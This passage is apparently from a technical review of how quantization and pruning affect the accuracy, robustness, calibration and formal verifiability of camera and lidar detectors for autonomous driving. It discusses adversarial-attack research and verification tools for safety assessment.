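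Finally, mAP scores each image separately. Suppose a detector finds 90% of pedestrians per image. If its misses are independent, the chance of missing the same person in ten images in a row is one in ten billion, and a tracker can bridge the gaps. If it instead misses the same one pedestrian in ten in every image as the car approaches, the score is identical, but the car hits that person. Quantization errors are more likely to resemble the second case, because rounding is deterministic and consecutive images of the same person are nearly alike.

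Tests on video can tell these cases apart, but they are rare for quantized networks. *Model Optimization for Multi-Camera 3D Detection and Tracking* (2026) reports one that used 100 seconds of footage from a warehouse. Converting the backbone, the part of the network that extracts image features, to INT8 reduced accuracy moderately. Also converting the attention layers, which combine information from different places, made tracking much less stable, and the system tracked a person continuously for only 5.7 seconds on average. Each time a driving system loses a pedestrian this way, it has to estimate their speed and direction again before it can predict whether they will step into the road.

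## Pruned camera and lidar detectors

Engineers retrain a network after pruning it, so a pruned detector differs from the original in both size and training, and a simple before-and-after test can't separate their effects. Several studies have found that smaller detectors perform better than the originals in rain, snow or noise. To use such a result in a safety argument, engineers have to know whether the smaller size helped or the retraining helped despite it.

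### A smaller lidar detector trained on bad weather

In *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Han, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to make lidar detectors both smaller and more robust. They tested two designs: PointRCNN, which works directly on the lidar's points, and SECOND, which first groups the points into small blocks of space called voxels. They tested both on cars, pedestrians and cyclists in two driving datasets, KITTI and ONCE, and reported the ONCE scores by distance.

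The researchers first made one corrupted copy of every training scan. The software removed points, added points, shifted them at random, scattered stray points around the scene, or simulated rain or snow, always at the fourth of five strengths.

Han and colleagues then used seven existing detectors together to label each clean scan and its corrupted copy, and scored how much the results changed. The score adds the average change in confidence, the average loss of overlap between matching boxes, and half the share of boxes without a match. Suppose the detectors find four cars in the clean scan and three of them in the corrupted one. If, on average, the confidence for those three changes by 0.1 and their boxes overlap by 80%, the score is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.5 × (1 − 3/4) = 0.425. In every epoch, they trained the network on the scans in order from the lowest score to the highest, so that the network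 would learn from stable scenes before difficult ones.

They also made the networks smaller. In PointRCNN they cut most layers to about 70% of their original width and reduced the number of points that each stage processes. In SECOND they narrowed some layers and changed the number of voxels. They chose these sizes before training the networks from scratch, so this is not pruning in the strict sense, which removes weights from a trained network. The study includes true pruning only for comparison.

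On corrupted KITTI scans, the small detectors scored higher than the published originals for all six pairs of detector and road user, by 3.26 points on average. On corrupted ONCE scans, they scored higher for five of six. The exception was PointRCNN on pedestrians, where the small version scored 3.87 and the original 4.19. The original scored only 4.95 even on clean scans, so neither version is usable for detecting pedestrians on ONCE.

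### Where the gain comes from

The table shows average precision for cars on KITTI with PointRCNN, at the moderate difficulty level. The times come from a desktop graphics card.

| Version | Clean | Corrupted | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.65 | 61.03 | 48.0 ms | 408 MB |
| Full size, retrained with corrupted scans | 80.01 | 64.73 | 46.9 ms | 408 MB |
| Full size, corrupted scans in sorted order | 82.12 | 67.12 | not given | not given |
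| Small, corrupted scans in sorted order | 80.04 | 64.35 | 38.5 ms | 188 MB |
| Small, corrupted scans without sorting | 77.22 | 63.20 | not given | not given |
| Single weights pruned | 62.84 | 49.16 | 47.0 ms | 440 MB |
| Single weights pruned in rounds | 77.85 | 62.31 | 47.5 ms | 440 MB |
| Channels pruned | 77.79 | 56.78 | 45.6 ms | 331 MB |

Retraining the full-size detector on corrupted scans raised its score by 3.70 points, slightly more than the small detector's gain of 3.32 points. Across both detectors and both datasets, the small and the retrained full-size versions differed by at most 0.74 points on corrupted cars, so the improvement over the original comes from the training. When the sorted order was also used, the full-size detector scored 2.77 points higher than the small one. Shrinking the network therefore reduced accuracy, but it also cut time by 20% and memory by 54%.

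Even the benefit of the training may be narrow. The test scans contained the same six corruptions at the same strength as the training scans, so the scores don't measure how well either detector would work in fog or real snow.

The evidence is weaker for pedestrians than for cars. Without sorting, the small PointRCNN scored 48.18 on clean KITTI pedestrians and 39.22 on corrupted ones, below the original's 54.81 and 43.86, even though only the small network had trained on corrupted scans. Sorting raised its scores to 57.36 and 46.26. A gain of 7 to 9 points is surprisingly large for reordering the same scans. Han and colleagues say they averaged over several training runs but don't give the spread, so chance could explain part of the gain.

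The small version of SECOND gained 0.81 points of average precision for pedestrians on corrupted data and lost 6.14 on clean data. If average precision could simply be weighted by driving time, the small version would detect pedestrians better overall only in a car that spent more than 88% of its time in conditions like those in the corrupted data.

True pruning, here the removal of whole channels from a trained network, lowered precision on clean scans in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset, detector and road user, but raised it on corrupted scans in 8. The pruned networks had probably trained on corrupted scans too. For cars on corrupted ONCE scans, the pruned SECOND scored 45.31, close to the retrained full-size version's 46.32 and far above the original's 35.92. One of the published values looks like a mistake, because the pruned SECOND scores higher for cyclists on corrupted KITTI scans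 (47.25) than on clean ones (44.75).

Removing single weights barely changed the running time and increased memory use, as the hardware limits of unstructured pruning would lead one to expect.

The ONCE results by distance are more useful to an assessor than the averages. For cars on corrupted scans, the small PointRCNN gained 14.97 points within 30 m, 6.55 points between 30 and 50 m, and 0.02 points beyond 50 m. A car needs about 12 m to brake to a stop from 50 km/h, so the largest gain covers the distances that matter for braking on city streets. Braking at the same rate from 130 km/h takes about 80 m, and at that distance the new detector is practically no better than the old one. It also took half a second per ONCE scan on the desktop card, and a car at 50 km/h travels 7 m in that time.

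### Losses concentrated in some classes

Well before the lidar study, *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker et al., 2019) reported that pruning an image classifier can leave its average accuracy almost unchanged while reducing accuracy mainly on certain classes and on rare or atypical images.

Cygert and Czyżewski (2021), in *Robustness in Compressed Neural Networks for Object Detection*, tested whether the same happens to detectors on driving data. They gradually pruned Faster R-CNN, an established camera detector, during training, removing either 30, 50 or 70% of its filters or 50, 80 or 95% of its individual weights. They reported averages over five training runs. The table gives average precision, from 0 to 1, with 70% of the filters removed. Cityscapes contains street scenes mostly from German cities, and BDD is a more varied driving dataset.

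| Class | Cityscapes, full size | Pruned | Pruned, class weights | BDD, full size | Pruned | Pruned, class weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.390 | 0.362 | 0.360 | 0.318 | 0.266 | 0.276 |
| Rider | 0.404 | 0.394 | 0.389 | 0.256 | 0.193 | 0.222 |
| Bicycle | 0.329 | 0.314 | 0.314 | 0.221 | 0.163 | 0.185 |
| Motorcycle | 0.256 | 0.221 | 0.233 | 0.218 | 0.150 | 0.179 |
| Car | 0.577 | 0.559 | 0.555 | 0.408 | 0.388 | 0.389 |
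| Bus | 0.495 | 0.432 | 0.478 | 0.417 | 0.339 | 0.369 |
| Truck | 0.265 | 0.210 | 0.233 | 0.392 | 0.322 | 0.350 |
| Train | 0.222 | 0.100 | 0.184 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| mAP | 0.367 | 0.324 | 0.343 | 0.279 | 0.228 | 0.246 |

On Cityscapes, pruning lowered the detection score by 3% for cars and 55% for trains. The BDD results matter more for safety because most of the loss was in detecting road users who aren't protected by a car's body. The score fell by 5% for cars, but by 16% for pedestrians, 25% for riders, 26% for bicycles and 31% for motorcycles. The 18% fall in mAP doesn't show this difference.

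Rarity explains part of the pattern. A class with few examples contributes little to the total training error, so a network with less capacity can do worse on that class without raising the total much. Cygert and Czyżewski add that some classes are inherently harder, because they resemble other classes or because other objects often hide them.

The best of several remedies tested was to change how much each class counts in training. Each class gets the weight √(t/f), where f is the share of training images that contain the class and t is a threshold the developer chooses. With t = 0.1, a class found in one image in 40 has a weight of 2, so each mistake on it counts double. A class found in 90% of images has a weight of one third.

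On BDD, the class weights improved the score for every class that the detector could find at all. On Cityscapes, they nearly doubled the score for trains and raised mAP from 0.324 to 0.343, but the scores for people and riders fell slightly. A developer who judged the repair by mAP alone would have missed those losses. The method doesn't require the weights to follow class frequency, so a developer could instead base them on how severe the consequences of missing an object of each class could be.

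Scores by class are still coarse, because pruning could make a detector miss more wheelchair users while barely changing its score for "person". Cygert and Czyżewski leave such subclasses to future work. Their example images also suggest uneven harm within a class, since the pruned network finds clearly visible objects but misses a partly hidden motorcycle.

### Pruned detectors in noise, blur and darkness

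Cygert and Czyżewski also tested the Cityscapes networks on artificially degraded images. They trained one set of networks in the ordinary way and another, labelled "varied" in the table, on images with random changes of colour, blur and noise. All values are mAP.

| Filters removed | Training | Clean | Noise | Blur | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ordinary | 0.352 | 0.000 | 0.049 | 0.152 |
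| 30% | ordinary | 0.352 | 0.000 | 0.037 | 0.134 |
| 70% | ordinary | 0.330 | 0.000 | 0.023 | 0.088 |
| None | varied | 0.367 | 0.194 | 0.126 | 0.258 |
| 30% | varied | 0.360 | 0.178 | 0.122 | 0.252 |
| 70% | varied | 0.324 | 0.103 | 0.113 | 0.221 |

With ordinary training, removing 30% of the filters left the score on clean images unchanged at 0.352. The score fell by 12% in simulated weather and by 24% under blur, losses that a test on clean images alone would have missed.

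Varied training had a much larger effect than pruning. The network with 70% of its filters removed and varied training scored 0.221 in weather, 45% more than the unpruned network with ordinary training. Compared with the unpruned network that had the same varied training, it scored 14% lower in weather and 47% lower in noise. As in the lidar study, the pruned network looks more robust than the original only because its training was better. The varied training also included changes in brightness and contrast, which are part of the weather tests, so those tests were not entirely new to these networks.

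Tests on real night images gave a similar result. Cygert and Czyżewski trained detectors on daytime images from EuroCity Persons, a dataset from 31 European cities, and tested them on day and night images. With ordinary training, removing 70% of the filters lowered scores by 8% in the day and 13% at night. Varied training reduced the night-time drop from pruning to 9% and left the daytime drop at 8%, but it also lowered daytime scores by about 0.01 for pruned and unpruned networks alike.

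Other researchers have made robustness part of the compression process. According to Han and colleagues, the usual pruning scores take little account of corrupted data. If corrupted images also influence which channels are pruned, a channel that is useful mainly in noise has a better chance of being kept. Varghese and colleagues developed a joint method for pruning and quantization, described in a chapter of *Deep Neural Networks and Data for Automated Driving*, a book from a German research project on safe AI for driving. The book's editors, Fingscheidt, Gottschalk and Houben (2022), report that the method produced networks more robust to various corruptions. To use such a result in a safety argument, a manufacturer would need to compare the compressed network with a full-size one that had the same robustness training.

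### Confidence after pruning

A car's detection threshold and any runtime monitor that reacts to low confidence depend on confidence calibration, meaning how well a network's confidence scores match how often it is right.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, we group the test results by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy within each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a network gives 600 answers with a confidence of 0.95, of which 90% are right, and 400 with a confidence of 0.60, of which 55% are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.05.

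Mitra, Schwalbe and Klein (2024), in *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs*, measured how pruning affects calibration and accuracy on corrupted images, using image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They pruned single weights, filters or channels from trained networks in steps of 10% up to 70%, retrained the networks for 40 epochs and ran each experiment three times. Pruning single weights lowered the calibration error at every step. Removing up to 40 to 50% of filters or channels kept the error at or below the original network's level, and removing more raised it only slightly. On corrupted images, accuracy stayed level or improved in every case except channel pruning of the ResNet-164 network, where it began to fall at about 60% pruning.

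These results are much more favourable than those for driving detectors, and the experiment's design helps explain why. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, so there is no rare class on which a pruned network could lose accuracy. The pruned networks also had 40 more epochs of training than the originals, and the comparison would have been fairer if the originals had been given the same extra training. The pruning percentages can also be misleading. In ResNet-110, filter pruning affected only one layer per block in the first of three stages. That stage holds about a twentieth of the weights in the standard design, so a pruning ratio of "70%" there removes only about 3% of the network.

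Mitra and colleagues also cite Hooker and colleagues for the opposite finding, that heavier pruning markedly reduces accuracy on corrupted images. Pruning can leave calibration and robustness intact, but CIFAR-10 images are too unlike street scenes for results on them to show that it has done so in a particular pedestrian detector.

Corruption strength mattered far more than pruning. At the highest strength, accuracy fell from over 90% to below 55%, and the calibration error rose by more than 400% in some cases. A monitor that relies on confidence would therefore be least trustworthy under severe corruption, when the car most needs it. A detector also produces no box for a pedestrian it misses, so there is no confidence to check. A pruned detector could therefore miss more people than the unpruned one even if its boxes were perfectly calibrated.

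### Pruned segmentation networks in 2026

*StaticSegFormer* (Bartels, Nazir and colleagues, 2026) shows how developers now prune segmentation networks and what they measure. The researchers, from the Technical University of Braunschweig and Volkswagen, pruned SegFormer, a network that assigns a class to every pixel. They removed a fixed share of its attention heads, parallel units that relate each part of an image to the others, after general pretraining and before training on street scenes.

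The score is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the number of pixels labelled correctly for each class by the number that belong to the class or carry its label, then averages the results over the classes. Removing half of the attention heads from the smallest SegFormer raised its speed on a data-centre graphics card from 23.6 to 31.7 images a second, and its mIoU on Cityscapes stayed at 76.2%. On ADE20K, a general collection of scenes with many more classes, mIoU fell from 37.4% to 35.3%.

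Some of the benefit again comes from a change other than pruning. Bartels and colleagues also replaced a computationally heavy operation in the decoder, the part of the network that produces the final labels, with a lighter one that had raised accuracy in earlier work. The unpruned network kept the old decoder. Without a test of the full set of heads with the new decoder, we don't know how much accuracy is lost by removing heads, and there could be a loss on Cityscapes too.

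They conclude that a large, heavily pruned network is better than a small, unpruned one. This is true for the number of operations but not always for speed. The third-smallest SegFormer with 30% of its heads needed fewer operations than the unpruned second-smallest (192 billion against 244 billion) and had a higher mIoU (80.5% against 78.5%), but it was slower, at 15.9 images a second against 17.4.

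The study also tested a dynamic method, which decides for each image which parts of the network to compute. It processed at most 2.5 images a second with the smallest SegFormer, because setting up a new calculation for every image took more time than the pruning saved. Dynamic pruning would also complicate a safety argument, since the network's calculations on the road would change from image to image.

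Bartels and colleagues report no scores by class and no tests on degraded images. Five years earlier, Cygert and Czyżewski had found that a network's average score on clean images can stay the same while its performance in bad weather falls. The unchanged 76.2% is therefore weak evidence that the pruned network is as safe as the original.

### Choosing how much to prune from how the car behaves

All of these studies leave the developer to decide how much accuracy to give up for a faster network. *Controller-aware Perception Neural Network Pruning for CPS Safety Optimization* (Chen, Song and colleagues, July 2026) proposes basing that decision on how the vehicle behaves. The researchers are mainly from the universities of Pittsburgh and North Carolina, with one from Alabama.

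They prune YOLOv8, a camera detector, and estimate the distance to each object from the size of its box. For every pruned version they measure two quantities. One is the average relative error in distance, with each missed object counted as an error of 100%. The other is the time the network takes per image, which they use as the interval between steering or speed commands. They redesign the controller for that interval and calculate every state the vehicle could reach if its measurements were wrong by the measured error. For a simple linear vehicle model, the set of possible states grows from one step to the next as

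X[k+1] = ΦX[k] ⊕ ΓU[k]

where X[k] is the set of possible states at step k, Φ describes how the vehicle moves without a command, U[k] is the set of commands that the faulty measurements could cause, Γ describes their effect, and ⊕ adds every member of one set to every member of the other. The safety measure D is the greatest distance between two states in the same set, at any step.

As a simplified example, suppose a controller corrects half of the measured offset from the lane centre at each step, and the measurement can be wrong by up to 0.2 m. A car that starts in the centre could be 0.1 m to either side after one step, 0.15 m after two, and eventually almost 0.2 m, so D approaches 0.4 m. A less accurate detector increases the 0.2 m measurement error, and a slower one makes the car follow each wrong command for longer. D therefore combines accuracy and delay in one number, and the developer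 can choose the smallest network that keeps D below a limit.

Chen and colleagues compared ten pruning methods on KITTI images with two vehicle models, one for keeping a small model car on a straight line and one for cruise control. For the model car, they set a limit of 9 on D. Pruning channels by network slimming, which Han and colleagues also tested, gave D = 8.54 and reduced the number of weights from about 68 million to 49 million. The other nine methods left practically the same number of weights but gave values between 490 and 258,083. For cruise control, where the limit was 49, network slimming gave 46.46 and the others gave between 223 and 229. The choice of method therefore mattered far more than the number of weights removed, and a rule such as "prune at most 30%" would not have kept D within the limits.

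The search is less impressive than the advertised 148-fold speedup suggests. Chen and colleagues fit a curve that predicts D from the amount of pruning. After 5,577 seconds of preparation, their method finds a suitable network in 841 seconds, compared with 124,800 seconds for trying every pruning level. A plain binary search took 2,683 seconds without that preparation, so the curve saves time only from about the fourth search onwards.

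These values of D are not yet evidence that a car is safe, although the idea is sound. Chen and colleagues explain that if D exceeds the width of the lane, no controller can guarantee that the car stays in it. If their lane-keeping values are in metres, as the equations suggest, the accepted value of 8.54 is wider than two ordinary lanes. They feed the error in the distance to an object ahead into both vehicle models, but neither model uses that distance. They also left partly hidden objects out of the evaluation and measured delay on a desktop graphics card.

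The most serious problem is that the calculation treats an average error as the largest possible one. Suppose a detector misses 5 of 100 pedestrians and estimates the distance to the other 95 with an error of 5%. The average error is (95 × 5% + 5 × 100%)/100 = 9.75%, and the calculation assumes that no measurement is wrong by more than that. But the car has no measurement at all for the five pedestrians the detector missed. To cover them, the method would need a separate limit on how long the detector can miss a pedestrian, which a developer can establish only from sequences of images.

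## Attacks on compressed networks, and proofs that rule them out

An adversarial input is an image that someone has altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, to make a network get it wrong. Such changes usually do much more harm than random noise of the same strength, because the attacker works out whether brightening or darkening each pixel brings the network closer to a mistake. A detector can therefore do well in tests with natural noise and blur but still fail under attack.

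Attacks that alter a camera image pixel by pixel matter to a safety argument because they show how close the nearest mistake is to an ordinary image. Someone who wanted to fool a real car would more likely put a sticker on a road sign. For some networks, researchers can also prove that no mistake exists within a given distance of an image, which no practical amount of testing can establish.

### Whether compression weakens resistance to attack

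Researchers measure a network's resistance to attacks by attacking every test image and counting how many the network still gets right. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel once, by the full amount allowed, in the direction that increases the network's error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the directions after each one, so it finds mistakes that FGSM misses.

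Studies conflict on whether compression makes networks easier to attack. *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner, 2023) compares 14 of them. Among these, Lin and colleagues (2019) found that ordinary quantization made networks easier to attack, while Wijayanto and colleagues (2019) found it could make them harder to attack. Wang and colleagues (2018) found pruned networks less robust than the originals to the FGSM attack. Jordao and Pedrini (2021) found pruned networks more robust, as did Guo and colleagues (2018) up to a certain amount of pruning.

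Differences in method explain much of the disagreement. The two studies that favour pruning did not use PGD, and in the experiments by Wang and colleagues neither the pruned network nor the original withstood it. An advantage against weak attacks may disappear against a strong one. Retraining also matters, since most networks resisted attacks better when researchers retrained them after pruning. The choice of comparison matters because a network pruned from a large, robust one usually beats a network of the same small size trained from scratch, but may not beat the large one.

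Adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images with their correct labels, had a more consistent effect. In several of the studies, quantized networks trained this way resisted attacks better than their full-precision counterparts. The studies also agree fairly well on heavy compression. Pavlitska and colleagues report that beyond a critical compression ratio, robustness falls first and accuracy later. If an engineer keeps pruning until accuracy on clean images starts to fall, the network may already have lost robustness.

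Quantized networks can also look more robust than they are. Rounding makes a network's output constant over small ranges of input, where the gradient is zero. A gradient-based attack such as PGD then has no direction to move in and fails, even though a small change to the input may cause a mistake. In *AERIAL*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) avoided this by attacking a simulated INT8 network that still provides usable gradients. Their networks classify recordings of brain activity. Under PGD, their EEGNet network was right in 22 to 24% of cases in FP32, with half its weights pruned, and in INT8 with or without quantization-aware training.

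That result is weaker evidence of equal robustness than it appears. The recordings fall into four classes, so guessing would be right 25% of the time, and every version scored slightly below that under attack. A weaker attack might have revealed differences between them. The real INT8 program also matched the simulation in only 95 to 98% of cases, so a developer has to repeat successful attacks on the deployed network.

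These results don't settle the question for a pedestrian detector, because 13 of the 14 studies in the review tested classifiers. In the other, Varghese and colleagues pruned and quantized a segmentation network for driving, but they tested it under natural corruptions, not attacks.

Someone with access to a network before conversion can also tamper with it so that it behaves normally at full precision and misbehaves only after quantization. Passing tests on the original network therefore does not rule out this attack. A manufacturer that buys a trained network needs to run its security tests on the deployed network and repeat them whenever the number format or conversion settings change.

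### Proving robustness with intervals

An attack that fails doesn't prove that there is nothing to find. Verification tools try to prove a definite property. A classifier N is robust at an image x, within a distance ε, if

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε: argmax N(x′) = argmax N(x)

where argmax picks the class with the highest score. The distance ‖x′ − x‖ is usually either the largest change to any single pixel value or the square root of the sum of all the squared changes.

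Testing every possible image is infeasible. A 52 × 52-pixel colour image contains 8,112 numbers. If each can stay the same or move one brightness level up or down, there are 3⁸¹¹², or about 10³⁸⁷⁰, possible images.

Interval bound propagation handles them all at once. It replaces each number by a range and carries the ranges through the network, layer by layer. The following tiny integer network takes two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and decides between "pedestrian" and "background":

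h₁ = round((x₁ + x₂)/4), h₂ = round((x₁ − x₂)/4)

pedestrian score = 2h₁, background score = 3h₂

Halves round up. A real network would also replace negative values with zero, but none occur here. For the image (20, 9), h₁ = round(7.25) = 7 and h₂ = round(2.75) = 3, so "pedestrian" has the higher score, 14 to 9. The table shows the ranges propagated through the network for changes of up to one and up to two levels per pixel.

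| Quantity | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 19 to 21 | 18 to 22 |
| x₂ | 8 to 10 | 7 to 11 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 27 to 31 | 25 to 33 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 9 to 13 | 7 to 15 |
| h₁ | 7 to 8 | 6 to 8 |
| h₂ | 2 to 3 | 2 to 4 |
| Pedestrian score | 14 to 16 | 12 to 16 |
| Background score | 6 to 9 | 6 to 12 |

For ε = 1, the lowest pedestrian score (14) is above the highest background score (9), which completes the proof. For ε = 2, both are 12, so the proof fails.

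The network is also robust for ε = 2, but the intervals fail to prove it because they combine scores that no single image can produce. The lowest pedestrian score requires x₁ = 18, while the highest background score requires x₁ to be 21 or 22. Splitting the range of x₁ removes the problem. If x₁ is between 18 and 20, the pedestrian score is at least 12 and the background score is at most 9. If x₁ is 21 or 22, the pedestrian score is at least 14 and the background score is at most 12. The pedestrian score is higher in both cases, which proves the property.

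This splitting is called branch and bound. It allows proofs that are not possible with plain intervals, but the number of pieces can double with every split, and intervals grow looser with each layer of a deep network.

### When the proof and the chip use different arithmetic

Most verification tools assume that a network calculates with real numbers of unlimited precision. To see what can go wrong, take the same small network without the rounding. The pedestrian score then exceeds the background score by

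m = 2(x₁ + x₂)/4 − 3(x₁ − x₂)/4 = (5x₂ − x₁)/4

For the image (13, 4) with ε = 1, the smallest margin is at (14, 3), where m = (15 − 14)/4 = 0.25. This is still positive, so the real-valued network is provably robust for this image and ε. The table compares three versions of the network at (14, 3).

| Arithmetic | h₁ | h₂ | Pedestrian | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rounding, division by 4 | 4.25 | 2.75 | 8.5 | 8.25 |
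| Rounding, division by 4 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| Rounding, division by 8 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The integer network from the previous example outputs "background", so the proof doesn't hold for it. Dividing by 8 instead halves the number of possible values for h₁ and h₂, which saves one bit. This coarser network outputs "pedestrian" for all nine images within the permitted range around (13, 4), so it is robust there, unlike the finer network.

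In *How Many Bits Does It Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) found the same behaviour in a classifier of handwritten digits. Adding bits could make the classifier robust at an image or make it lose that robustness, and whether the real-valued network was robust at an image didn't reliably predict whether a quantized version was. A manufacturer therefore can't use a proof for the 16-bit version as a proof for the 8-bit version, or the other way round.

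A tool can avoid the mismatch by translating every integer operation into logic and using a solver to search for a counterexample. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, proved that this exact problem is PSPACE-hard in general, while the real-valued problem is in NP, a class that computer scientists believe to be easier. Their improvements made the solver up to a thousand times faster than earlier methods, though only for small networks. When the number of bits is fixed, as in an INT8 classifier, and the property is simple, the quantized problem is also in NP, because one run of the network is enough to check a proposed counterexample. Solving it can still take far too long in practice.

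Floating-point networks also round, but by much less. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) still found inputs that a network misclassified even though a verifier had declared them safe. The verifier calculated the limits of robustness so tightly that even a tiny rounding error could cross them. A more cautious method might leave enough room to absorb the rounding.

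Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on a cautious and very fast method. A Lipschitz constant L limits how much the margin m can change for each unit of change in the input. The network is robust at x if

m(x) > L × ε

In the two-pixel example, L = √(1² + 5²)/4 ≈ 1.27, using Euclidean distance. The margin at (13, 4) is 1.75, so the check certifies robustness within a distance of 1. But this certificate is false for the integer network, which classifies (13, 3), exactly 1 away, as "background", with 8 points against 9.

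*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler et al., 2025) describes a program that certifies the robustness of neural networks. Its developers proved the program correct, but only for networks that calculate with real numbers. Murray searched near the decision boundaries of three image classifiers and found that the program issued false certificates for all three.

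| Number format | Distances at which certificates were false |
|---|---|
| 64-bit | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| FP32 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| FP16 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |

These distances are small compared with the 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141 normally used for the three classifiers. The FP16 distances come closest, reaching about a sixteenth of 0.141. At the normal distances, Murray's search found no false certificates for the ordinary FP32 networks on any test image.

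Murray then assumed an attacker who could change the weights. He altered the digit classifier so that its rounding errors grew about a million times larger, while its behaviour in real arithmetic stayed practically the same. Its accuracy fell from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but for 24 of them he found a nearby image that the network classified differently. For the other two classifiers, he refuted 204 and 370 certificates, or 2.5% and 7.9%. More certificates could be false, because the search doesn't find every counterexample.

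Murray's remedy is a larger margin, which must cover L × ε plus the most that rounding could change the outputs anywhere within the permitted distance. The check takes milliseconds per input on an ordinary processor, and Murray ran it on a test set of 500,000 physics measurements. Few inputs lost their certificates except on CIFAR-10, where extra measurements of the network before deployment restored most of them.

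The method covers fully connected networks in floating point, so it doesn't apply directly to a convolutional INT8 detector. It also assumes that the chip rounds every operation to the nearest value in the standard way. A manufacturer would have to check that the compiled program does so.

### Proofs for the quantized network itself

In *Quantization-Aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (2022), Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues included the integer rounding in the intervals, as in the first worked example. They also used these intervals during training, so the network learned weights that keep them narrow. When the intervals are inconclusive, their method, which runs entirely on a graphics processor, splits the input range and tries again. It always finishes because an integer network has only finitely many possible inputs. They tested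 it on small image classifiers.

Training for provability can greatly reduce accuracy, even without quantization. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists recent classifiers trained to be easy to verify. One CIFAR-10 classifier, trained for changes of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255, classified 85.37% of clean images correctly and was both correct and provably robust on 60.28%. For a version trained for changes of up to 8 levels, these figures were 57.74% and 34.60%. The ordinary classifiers that Mitra and colleagues pruned classified over 90% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly.

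A manufacturer may prefer to verify the network it already has. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for networks quantized with PyTorch, a common development tool. The method writes the whole network as linear equations and inequalities over integers, which a solver can decide exactly. To save time, it first searches for a counterexample with a gradient-based attack and narrows the variables' ranges by bound propagation. It was faster than earlier exact methods and handled larger networks, though these were still far smaller than a car's detector.

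Developers often try several compressed versions before choosing one, and repeating every proof each time is slow. In *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022) reused parts of the original proof. In the two-pixel network, for example, any image that produces an h₁ of at least 7 and an h₂ of at most 4 is classified as "pedestrian", because 14 is greater than 12. Once a tool has proved this for the last layer, it can stop as soon as an image's ranges for h₁ and h₂ fall inside that region. Compression also changes the later layers, so the tool must check the region again for each new version, but it can then use the result for many images. This made verification up to 4.1 times faster, though the original proof alone still doesn't cover the compressed network.

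A more direct way to connect the two networks is to prove that their outputs differ by at most δ over a stated set of inputs. If the original network's highest score leads every other by more than 2δ, the compressed network must pick the same class, since at worst the highest score falls by δ and another rises by δ. The bound can also differ between scores. In the two-pixel example, rounding changes h₁ and h₂ by at most 0.5 each, so it changes the pedestrian score by at most 1 and the background score by at most 1.5. Around (20, 9) with ε = 2, the real-valued margin is at least (35 − 22)/4 = 3.25, which exceeds the combined change of 2.5, so the integer network must agree there. Around (13, 4), the lowest margin is 0.25, which is too small to guarantee agreement.

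*ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) provides such a comparison for pairs of networks with the same structure, including pairs that differ only in the precision of their weights. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2023) extends the idea to networks with quantized weights and activations. Both papers use small networks. For example, the aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Paulsen and colleagues tested have only 300 neurons each.

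A proof that limits how much quantization can change a network's output may be the most useful type for a safety argument, because it directly limits new errors. Suppose a car ignores boxes with a confidence below 0.50, and a proof shows that quantization changes the confidence by at most 0.03 over a set of images. The quantized network will then still detect every pedestrian in those images that the original detected with a confidence of at least 0.53, so the developer can concentrate on those between 0.50 and 0.53. Nobody appears to have proved a useful limit of this kind for a full-size driving detector.

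### The largest detectors verified by late 2026

The annual competition is the best measure of what verification tools can do. In 2026, its organizers ran 13 tools on equally priced cloud computers, and each tool had to prove a property or produce a counterexample within a time limit. The table gives the best result for each perception-related problem set.

| Problem set | Network | Cases | Proved | Refuted |
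|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small YOLOv2 | Object detector, images of 52 × 52 pixels | 72 | 66 | 0 |
| CCTSDB-YOLO | About 100,000 parameters, only two inputs vary | 39 | 11 | 28 |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.8 million parameters, 1.2 million inputs | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic signs | Binarized classifiers, 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| VGG-16 | Classifier, 138 million parameters, 150,528 inputs | 18 | 18 | 0 |
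| MetaRoom | Classifiers of indoor objects seen by a moving camera | 100 | 93 | 6 |
| cGAN | Estimates of the distance to a vehicle in generated images | 21 | 8 | 12 |

Among the networks with a large share of successful proofs, the small YOLOv2 is the closest to a road detector. Its designers replaced the backbone of the original YOLOv2 with a much smaller network and used adversarial training. For each image, the tools had to prove that at least one box would still identify the same object with sufficient confidence under any permitted change. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved this in 66 cases, with time limits that averaged five minutes per case.

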